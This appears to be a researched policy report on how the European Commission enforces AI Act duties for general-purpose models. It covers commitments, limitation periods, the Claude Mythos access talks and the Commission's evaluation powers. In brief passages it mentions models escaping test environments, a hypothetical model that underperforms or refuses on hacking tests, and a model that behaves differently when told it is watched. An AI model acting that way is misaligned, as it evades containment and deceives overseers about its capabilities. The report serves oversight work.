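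Tern might offer to move its weights to separate servers, require two employees to approve any access and pay an outside firm to test its security every three months. If the Commission accepts, Tern avoids a formal request for measures, and perhaps a finding that it broke the law. The Commission gets the changes without proving an infringement. But it doesn't have to accept, and it might well refuse if it thought the stolen copy of the model required stronger action.

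The procedure covers only commitments that address a systemic risk, so a provider cannot use it if its model presents no such risk, or to settle a dispute about its copyright policy. A promise made in a dialogue before a request for information or an evaluation doesn't become binding. To make it binding, the provider would have to offer it again in a dialogue about measures.

It is unclear how much the Commission must know before it accepts a company's commitments. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Article 93(3) does not repeat this condition for commitments. As worded, it could allow the Commission to accept an offer before anyone has tested the model on its behalf. That would be quicker, which matters when a model is already on the market, but the Commission would have to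 judge the offer largely on the company's own account of the risk.

Two older EU laws have similar procedures. In competition cases, Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 allows companies to offer commitments after the Commission has explained its concerns in a preliminary assessment. The Commission must publish a summary and invite comments before it makes the commitments binding. Under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, very large platforms and search engines can offer commitments once the Commission has opened proceedings. The AI Act does not require the Commission to issue a preliminary assessment, open proceedings or invite public comments. A company can therefore settle earlier, but researchers and competitors may have no chance to object if its commitments are too weak.

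The three laws also differ in what happens if the company breaks a commitment. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a binding commitment in a competition case, and up to 6% under the Digital Services Act. It does not have to prove the original infringement first. For example, TikTok committed to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024. TikTok would risk a fine simply by bringing the programme back.

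Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. The closest ground is failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". The European Commission could argue that this covers a commitment it has made binding under that article. But a court might not accept the argument, because the company offers a commitment, rather than the Commission requesting it, and the Commission's implementing regulation mentions commitments and measures separately.

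The Commission has slower but more secure options. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, it can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its binding commitments, if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It could then try to prove that the company had infringed the Act all along, for instance by failing to protect its weights properly. It could also turn the broken commitment into a formal request for measures and fine the company if it ignored the request.

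Article 6 fits less well if the company settled before the Commission had opened proceedings, because there would be none to reopen. The Commission would presumably open proceedings for the first time, and the company might object that the Commission had already declared the matter closed. To avoid this argument, the Commission could state in its decision that the declaration holds only while the company keeps its commitments.

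### How an invitation extends the time for a fine

The Commission cannot wait indefinitely to punish an infringement. Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives it five years from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from the day it ends. Any action that the Commission takes for the purpose of an investigation or proceedings restarts the five years. The article lists four examples:

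- requests for documentation or other information
- requests for access to a model in order to evaluate it
- invitations to a structured dialogue
- the opening of proceedings.

An invitation counts whether it comes before a request for information, an evaluation or measures. The Commission may restart the period more than once, but it must impose the fine within ten years at the latest. Time that a case about its decision spends before the Court of Justice of the European Union does not count. Leaving court cases aside, the last day for a fine is the earlier of two dates:

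latest restart + 5 years, or end of the conduct + 10 years

Suppose a company's technical documentation is inadequate until the company corrects it on 1 March 2027. The AI Office learns of the inadequacy and invites the company to a structured dialogue on 1 February 2028. The talks produce no result, and the Commission returns to the matter four years later.

| Date | What happens | Last day for a fine |
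|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The conduct ends | 1 March 2032 |
| 1 February 2028 | The AI Office invites the company to a structured dialogue | 1 February 2033 |
| 1 June 2032 | The Commission requests information | 1 March 2037 |

The invitation gives the Commission 11 more months. Without it, the request of June 2032 would have come three months too late. The request would move the limit to 1 June 2037, but the ten-year maximum caps it at 1 March 2037. If the company challenged a Commission decision in the matter and the case lasted 18 months, the maximum would move to 1 September 2038. The dates may differ by a day or two because periods under the regulation begin on the next working day.

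The later an invitation comes within the five-year limit, the more time it adds. An invitation sent a month after the conduct ended would add a month, and one sent a month before the limit would add almost five years. An invitation sent while the infringement continues adds nothing, because the five years have not begun. This will usually be the case if a company leaves a model on the market without adequate safeguards.

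The duties took effect in August 2025, so August 2030 is the earliest that the time limit could prevent the Commission from punishing a breach.

Informal contact might sometimes restart the period too, because the four actions in Article 10 are only examples and the general rule covers "any action" for the purpose of an investigation. A meeting during training, when nobody suspects an infringement, would not qualify, but a letter with detailed questions about a particular incident might, even if the AI Office calls it informal. The company could argue that the office was only gathering background information and had not begun to investigate.

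The two sides could also disagree about which conduct an invitation covers. An action restarts the limitation period only for the conduct that the Commission is investigating, so an invitation to discuss stolen weights should not give the Commission more time to fine the same company over its copyright policy. But the regulation does not require the invitation to describe the conduct. If the invitation refers only to "compliance with the AI Act", a court may have to decide years later which conduct the AI Office meant.

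## What did the EU's talks over Claude Mythos achieve?

The European Commission and Anthropic were in talks about the company's Claude Mythos models by April 2026. The Commission could not require access to a model before 2 August, so until then it had to rely on informal contact. It got access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing one of the models in September. That access came late, and the Commission did not get it for the AI Office.

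### Why the model worried regulators

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. It said the model matched top human security researchers at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into a program. It therefore kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. According to *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026), 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received the model for defensive use only. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

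Most of the evidence about the model came from Anthropic. According to company figures reported in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, Mythos turned a flaw into a working attack on its own 72.4% of the time, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, almost never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos independently and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

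The first partners were mostly American, which was a problem for European authorities because European banks, power companies and governments use much of the same software. A bank in Frankfurt could be running a program in which Mythos had found a serious flaw and not learn of it until the program's maker published a fix. If an attacker obtained a similar model before then, the bank would be exposed.

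### Talks without access

On 17 April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its models, including some not yet available in the EU. According to Income Magazine, citing Reuters, he said that because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, it had to assess and reduce the risks of its services whether or not it offered them in Europe.

Regnier relied on the Code because it was less certain that the Act applied. The Act's duties depend on a company placing its model on the EU market, and it was debatable whether a release to about 50 chosen partners counted. But the Commission could not have punished Anthropic in April for ignoring the Code. Regnier's statement mainly gave the Commission a reason to ask questions about a model that few people in Europe could use.

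Finance ministers meeting in Brussels on 4 and 5 May pressed for European companies to get access to Mythos, according to Reporter.gr, which cited Bloomberg. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said the aim was to let companies test their resilience to cyberattacks. He also said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks. The talks had therefore produced some information within about a month, apparently all of it from Anthropic.

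On 6 May, a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in the model and that other companies would soon have models like it. As the office had no access to Mythos, its analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had reported. Sioli was also more cautious than Regnier about the Code. She hoped Anthropic would have taken all the precautions in it if and when it released Mythos to the public.

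The next day, Regnier said the Commission wanted a "full picture" of the risks to European companies and consumers, and that Anthropic had to provide assurances and reduce those risks. But Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) also quotes him as saying this was not a question of access. By then, the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times.

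### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI changed the discussion on 11 May by offering the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for cybersecurity work. It had released this version as a limited preview four days earlier, announcing it in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026) reports that the offer was part of an "EU Cyber Action Plan", under which OpenAI would also work with companies and national authorities.

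OpenAI's offer also covered the AI Office, which was to receive both GPT-5.5 and the cyber version, according to Newman and Figueiredo's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (2026). The Commission hadn't decided who should use them. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) mentions three candidates: ENISA, the AI Office and DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the office.

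Regnier welcomed the offer and compared it with the talks with Anthropic, which he called "good exchanges", though he said he could not yet speculate about access. A journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, he avoided the question and said that OpenAI's solution would be "an ideal outcome" with Anthropic too. It is therefore unclear whether, by this point, Anthropic had refused a request or the Commission had not made one.

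The comparison was also a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, so sharing a specialised version with a few officials added little risk. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to share it, since Anthropic's competitors were, as LaCasse observes, positioning themselves as alternatives. Anthropic was holding back a model that it considered too dangerous for general release, and each additional user increased the risk that someone would steal or misuse it. When reporters asked how the Commission would protect such a model, Regnier promised precautions but gave no details.

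### From an offer to a test

Pressure on both sides continued through May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

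On 1 June, the Commission confirmed "several productive meetings" and welcomed progress on "potential future access", according to CNA. The EU did not yet have access, despite some headlines that week to the contrary. An ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still agreeing the conditions (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*).

Two obstacles then held up access over the summer. One was security on the European side. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said the priority was to establish a framework for secure access. The other was that the two sides had to agree how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while ENISA used the model. If ENISA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the Commission's network, for example, the model would process details of every weakness it found, and Anthropic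 might be able to read them.

The US government was the other obstacle. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the government's permission to share the model. The Commission took the matter up with American officials. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, released three days earlier. These were Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to approved partners, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. CEPS reports that the government cited a claimed "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards.

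The Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences of Anthropic's decision to restrict access, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul* (2026). It publicly complained about unequal treatment, as the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) indicates. The White House later eased the restrictions, but it remained unclear for some time whether foreign institutions could use Mythos.

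On 10 September, 101 days after the statement on "potential future access", Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls this a partial achievement because ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment. Regnier also said that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier.

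### The terms of access

Neither side seems to have published the terms, but the general rules of Project Glasswing give some idea of what Anthropic probably asked for. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries and said that each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. The statement doesn't name ENISA. Partners may use the model only for defensive purposes. Since May, they have been able to share what they find with outsiders, including regulators, so the programme's rules alone would not stop ENISA from telling the AI Office about its results.

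Partners in June paid $25 for every million tokens they fed into Mythos and $125 for every million it produced, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. A test with 100 million tokens of input and 10 million of output would cost

100 × $25 + 10 × $125 = $3,750

so money is unlikely to have held up the talks, even if ENISA had to pay the full price.

These rules may not all apply to ENISA. The reports that it would join Project Glasswing date from June, and the Commission's September statement, as reported, mentioned only access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because ENISA would learn something about Anthropic's safeguards from a version that refuses most requests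 to write an attack, but much less about what the model could do for someone who had removed them.

OpenAI has published more about its programme, though not the terms for ENISA. It said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's powers took effect, that it had worked with EU and national cyber agencies since May to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. It did not mention the AI Office as a user, and nobody seems to have said publicly whether the office took up the May offer.

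### Who got what they wanted

The AI Office and ENISA wanted different things from Mythos, though politicians and reporters often spoke of "access" as if everyone wanted the same thing. The AI Office needed to know how dangerous the model was and what Anthropic was doing about it. ENISA, which advises the EU and its member states on cybersecurity, had a use for the model as a tool. In October, when ENISA was testing models from the French company Mistral AI, a spokesperson said the agency was especially interested in whether they could identify, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Its interest in Mythos was presumably similar.

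Banks and finance ministries wanted protection. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos, partly so they could compete on equal terms, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*. Several American banks were already using it.

| | What they wanted | What they are known to have got by September 2026 |
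|---|---|---|
| AI Office | A full picture of the risks, and assurances from Anthropic | Meetings and a briefing |
| ENISA | A model to find and fix flaws with, and to test | Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Banks and finance ministries | Tests of European companies' own systems | Nothing directly from the talks |

ENISA could help banks indirectly by looking for flaws in software they use and reporting them to its makers. But it could not examine every bank's systems, and some banks did not wait. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that BNP Paribas, for example, expanded its partnership with Mistral AI.

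It is also uncertain how much protection access would have given. Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, and that defenders now struggle to verify and fix them all. A survey by ENISA also suggests that fixing flaws is slow. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the surveyed EU companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems. A company that slow would have gained little from hearing about a new flaw in May. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's hearing that existing models were already helping companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that he did not expect a "doomsday".

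ENISA's tests do not seem to have produced any public results yet. The agency's assessment of EU cybersecurity, which Help Net Security covered on 11 November, mentions Mythos, but ENISA was still working out how AI should affect its rating of the overall threat.

### Why ENISA's access is not a model evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test a model, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. The Next Web's September article presents the tests as one of the first examples of the Act at work, but attributes the regulators' power to Article 55 instead. ENISA is a separate agency with no power of its own over AI developers. The Commission could perhaps appoint ENISA's specialists as experts, but Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal request.

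The Commission could not use Article 92 until 2 August, so before then Anthropic could refuse access without risking a fine. In May, Regnier warned that once the powers were in force, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". The Next Web's June article was therefore wrong that the Act had no way to compel an American company to share a model with regulators, since the Commission would be able to use that power two months later.

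ENISA's access appears to be voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it on whatever terms the two sides agreed. If ENISA finds something alarming, the Commission could not order measures against a systemic risk based on ENISA's results alone, because they do not come from an evaluation under Article 92. But the results could persuade the Commission to request information or start such an evaluation.

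Article 92 also has limits that made voluntary talks necessary. It does not let the Commission demand a tool that an EU agency could use to search its own software for flaws, and it gives banks nothing. Even in August, most of what Europeans had asked for in May still depended on Anthropic's agreement.

### A success for talks, or a lesson in dependence?

The Commission can fairly claim that the talks worked. For most of the period it had no power to demand anything, yet it got information within weeks and an offer of access within two months. An EU agency then received a newer model than the one first discussed, without a formal decision or a court case. A legal demand might not have been quicker in the summer, because Anthropic could not have obeyed both an EU order to hand over Mythos 5 and the American order that prohibited it.

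Critics can point out that the EU controlled little of this. Anthropic decided whether to share Mythos, which body would get it and which version. The Decoder concluded in May that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering access. OpenAI's offer supports that view as much as Anthropic's reluctance does, since OpenAI was also free to refuse access.

The delay made Mythos less useful as an early warning. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. ENISA waited another 100 days, between a quarter and just over half of the time that defenders had by that estimate. By then, OpenAI had released Astra and claimed that it was more capable than Anthropic's models. ENISA had Astra too, so it still had a powerful tool.

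The dates do not show whether the threat of legal powers made a difference. Anthropic made its offer two months before 2 August and gave ENISA the model 39 days after it. The company may have wanted to settle before the Commission could compel it, or it may have been waiting for the White House. The Commission hasn't said which.

The case against relying on talks is strongest for the AI Office, which supervises Anthropic but is not known to have tested Mythos. It had to judge the most worrying model of the spring largely from what others told it. ENISA's delay is weaker evidence because it had several causes, including the security of the agency's own systems and decisions in Washington that no EU law could have changed.

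## What information and model access can the Commission demand?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information about a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act, and access to the model for testing under Article 92. Before then, it could only ask for them. The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks, so a company will often hear from the AI Office before it receives a formal demand.

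### What can prompt a demand

The Commission can request information whenever it needs that information to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. No particular event has to trigger the request, so a newspaper article could be enough to start an inquiry.

Many requests will probably begin with the provider's own reports. Suppose Tern, the fictional company, reports that its model did badly on a hacking test, but the samples it sends show the model refusing to try. The AI Office may then want the full test logs. Requests can also follow incidents. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI in October whether their models' break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

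Under *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered itself. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts for two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

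The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, presumably 31 of the 60, to support an alert before the panel can send it. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, but even a unanimous alert doesn't oblige it to act. An alert does give the Commission a documented reason, from outside experts, to test a model straight away.

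Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can complain under Article 89. A company that sells a medical chatbot based on Tern's model might do so if Tern refused to explain the model's limitations. In its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission asks for a reasoned complaint about a breach of Articles 53 to 55, with evidence where possible. The complainant must identify itself. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant before it closes them.

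The public has no equivalent channel for models. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A researcher who finds that a model is dangerous can still write to the office, but does not have the formal standing of a complainant.

Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can instead use the whistleblower tool, which lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Their reports could be the office's best source on matters that outsiders cannot see. If Tern's managers had known about the theft of the model's weights for weeks before they reported it, an employee could tell the office which emails and security logs to request.

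### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 91, the European Commission may request the documentation that a provider should already have drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The additional information could be almost anything relevant, such as test logs, emails about a decision to release a model, or written answers to questions.

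It is less clear whether the Commission can make a provider create information. If the AI Office wants to know how Tern's model performs on a test that Tern never ran, Tern could argue that Article 91 covers only information Tern already has, and that the Commission can run the test itself under Article 92. The Commission could reply that if Tern has no results for an important risk, it has probably failed to assess that risk.

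A request must state its purpose and specify what the Commission wants, so a demand for "everything about safety" would probably be too vague. The Act sets no minimum time for the provider to respond, but the Commission may extend its deadline if the provider explains before then why it needs more time.

Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The material must be sent digitally, with a certified electronic signature. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission treats a document that contains malware as not received. This could be a problem if the AI Office asks for attack code that a model has written, so the provider and the AI Office would be wise to agree on a safe format first.

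The implementing regulation also covers information that a provider shares in real time, for instance through an API. The Commission decides how the provider shares it and for how long. After an incident, for example, the AI Office might want a live count of attempts to misuse a model. The regulation doesn't clearly create a power to demand such a feed, so the Commission would presumably have to justify the demand under Article 91.

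The Commission's powers have two important limits. Article 91 applies only to the provider and its representative, so the Commission cannot use it to demand documents from other companies, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. The Act also does not directly empower the Commission to interview a provider's staff or inspect its offices. The law firm Orrick (2024) contrasts this with the Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large "gatekeeper" platforms.

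The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. It could therefore inspect OpenAI's premises to investigate ChatGPT as a product, but not to investigate the model inside it. In practice, the two investigations might be hard to separate.

The scientific panel can also send the Commission a "duly substantiated" request for information it needs for its work, and the Commission may then demand that information from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* also lets the panel ask to see what the provider sends back, with due regard for trade secrets. Article 91(3), which provides for these requests, seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph contains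 the criteria for choosing the panel's members, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). A court would probably read the reference as meaning Article 68(3).

### Does the provider have to answer?

Article 91(5) requires a provider to supply the information that the European Commission requests, and under Article 101 the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

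There is doubt about this because other EU laws distinguish between two kinds of request. In competition cases, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a "simple request", but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision. The Digital Services Act has a similar system. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reports that Microsoft did not respond to a first request about its search engine in March 2024. In May, the Commission sent a legally binding request and warned of sanctions.

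The Mondaq article describes the same arrangement for AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1), where a provider does not have to answer a simple request. It describes requests to model providers as legally binding.

Article 91 provides for only one kind of request. If Tern received a letter under Article 91 headed "Simple request for information", it would have to answer despite the heading. If the letter were based on the rules for AI systems instead, Tern could decline unless the Commission had adopted a decision. If it cited both, Tern would have to work out which questions concerned its model and which its chatbot.

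Providers probably have to answer the Commission's requests for information. Article 101 lists failure to comply separately from supplying false information, which would make little sense if providers were free to ignore a request. Article 91(4) also requires the request to mention fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and the word "incomplete" suggests that an answer is mandatory. In the rules for AI systems, as Mondaq describes them, the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer only if a decision required the answer. A company that wanted to stay silent could still argue that Article 91(4) doesn't require the request to mention fines for failing to answer.

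A company that misunderstood the heading could still cite it to contest a fine. Fines require intent or negligence, and the company could say it relied on the meaning of "simple request" elsewhere in EU law. The Commission could end that argument by sending a reminder that the answer is compulsory.

### When the Commission can test a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. If a model is classified as having systemic risk, the Office can also test it to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first requesting information under Article 91.

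Information can be insufficient even if the provider has answered every question. Tern might truthfully report that its safeguards passed every test it ran, but the office may not be able to judge from documents alone whether the tests were hard enough.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation but does not need its approval. The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to evaluate models on OpenAI or Anthropic yet. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to them.

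To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that sets out the reasons, the technical means and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds, which matter more than they might seem to. Suppose the office has 500 hacking tasks, wants the model to try each one 20 times, and expects each attempt to use 200,000 tokens:

500 × 20 × 200,000 = 2 billion tokens

The test would take 23 days at 1,000 tokens per second, but just over two days at 10,000. A provider could therefore obstruct an evaluation by giving the evaluators a slow connection. The implementing regulation prohibits constraints that "materially impede" their work.

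### What each form of access can reveal

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation gives a longer list but doesn't rank the forms of access or explain what each is for. The AI Office might want to know, for example, whether Tern's model could help someone break into a power company's network.

Through an ordinary API, the evaluators see roughly what a customer sees. They can give the model hacking tasks and count how many it completes. If it completes most of them, that is important evidence that it can hack. If it fails, they may not know why, since it could have refused to try or a separate filter could have blocked its answer.

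"Internal access" could settle this. The regulation doesn't define the term, but it presumably means using the model as Tern's staff do, including versions that never reach customers. Testing a version without safeguards would show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The evaluators might also see reasoning that the public product hides, and notice if the model had recognised the task as a test.

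Source code shows how Tern built and tested the model and how the software around it works. The evaluators might find that Tern's own hacking test stopped the model after ten minutes, or that its misuse filter checks only English text. But what the model has learned is in its weights, so nobody can predict how well it will hack by reading the training code.

With the weights, the evaluators can test what a thief could do with the model. For example, they can briefly retrain it on their own computers to stop it refusing requests, then measure what it can do. They can also examine the model's internal calculations as it runs, which may give clues that its answers do not. This requires a lot of hardware. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte AI chips and leave no room to run the model.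 Each extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft.

To find out how Tern runs the model, the evaluators need access to the infrastructure that hosts it, since the weights would not show them this. With that access, they can check who can copy the weights, whether the monitoring tools are on, and whether a model in a supposedly closed test environment can reach the internet. This kind of access would have been useful after the summer's incidents, in which models got out of such environments.

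The Commission may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is using the model. For example, the evaluators could pause the model halfway through an attack, change its memory, and let it continue. If it stops attacking when its memory contains a note that a person is watching, but carries on without the note, they have learned that the note affects its behaviour, which an ordinary record of the attack would not show.

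Finally, the Commission may ask for every level of access the provider gives its employees. The evaluators could then combine the other forms of access and use Tern's internal tools, and Tern could not withhold a better version of the model that its own researchers use. But the regulation is about access to the model, so the evaluators probably aren't entitled to interview employees.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission might justify a demand for the weights if it suspected that thieves could easily remove the model's safeguards, but it could hardly do so just to check whether Tern has a copyright policy.

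### Switching off the logs

Companies normally record who uses their models and for what. If a provider recorded the Commission's evaluation, it could see the questions, work out what the Commission suspected and train its next model to pass the same tests. The Commission may therefore require the provider to disable logs that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation.

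ENISA's talks with Anthropic raised a similar problem, because the company might have been able to see weaknesses in EU systems. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission can settle the matter by decision. The problem would be smaller if the evaluators ran the model on the Commission's own machines, because Tern would then have no logs to disable.

Switching off logs could also leave Tern with no record of an intruder using the evaluators' account to copy the weights. The Commission and Tern could reduce this risk by logging large file transfers but not the evaluators' queries.

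### Who may do the testing

If the Commission appoints independent experts instead of using its own staff, it can select them through an open call, keep a list of approved experts for later use, or buy their services through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge whether an expert is independent of AI providers, the Commission must consider:

- shared ownership, management, staff or resources
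- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

Experts must declare their interests and stay independent while they work on the evaluation. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has with a provider, but the implementing regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have one.

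The Commission will probably need this flexibility. The Code of Practice requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators, so many of the people with the most experience of advanced models will have had a recent contract with a developer. An evaluator who tested Tern's model for Tern in July 2027 would still have that contract counted against them in June 2028, even if the Commission wanted them to test a competitor's model. If the Commission excluded everyone in this position, it might have few experienced evaluators left.

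A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert is unsuitable, but it can't veto the appointment. Its objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

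### What the industry objected to

The Commission consulted on a draft of these rules in the spring. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of a trade association for technology companies, asked for many changes. Going by the association's description of the draft, it got some of them:

| Objection in April 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
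|---|---|
| Providers could not formally object to an expert | Changed: they can send reasoned observations |
| The Commission only had to take experts' security into account | Changed in part: it must also assess their security, and they must maintain it |
| Providers could not suggest secure ways to share real-time data | Changed in part: the Commission may invite suggestions |
| The Commission could have logs disabled and removed | Narrowed: it can have them disabled, as far as necessary |
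| Access could be as wide as that of employees | Kept |
| Members of the scientific panel could carry out evaluations | Kept |
| One expert could evaluate competing companies | Kept |

Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so the association's request did not necessarily cause them. The association also wanted experts to delete data when their contracts end. The final text addresses this indirectly by making experts subject to Article 78(2) of the Act, which requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

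The main dispute was over how much access the Commission should have. CCIA Europe argued that APIs should be the preferred method and that the draft went beyond Article 92, which it quoted as allowing APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools". The article's next three words, which CCIA Europe left out, are "including source code", so its complaint about that form of access is weak. It has a better case on employee-level access, which the Act doesn't mention, though a court might well accept it as one of the "further" means.

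The association also wanted the regulation to make access to a model a last resort. The Act already comes close to this for compliance checks, but not for investigations of systemic risk, where several rounds of questions beforehand could take too long.

The association argued that providers need logs to meet their own cybersecurity duties under Article 55. It suggested that the Commission leave logging on and protect its tests in other ways, such as confidentiality commitments and controlled environments. The objection is serious, and the limit in the final text answers only part of it, because the Commission decides how much logging must be disabled. A provider that disagreed would have to persuade the Commission or go to court.

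### How ready is the AI Office?

These powers are of little use without people who can test advanced models, and the AI Office was slow to fill its most important technical posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the head of the AI safety unit arrived 18 months after the office was set up. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024. The following May, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but had not yet found anyone.

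The AI Office filled the adviser's post just as enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for his work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. His duties will include supporting the office's work on testing and evaluation. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting.

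Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission can also hire outside help, and has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

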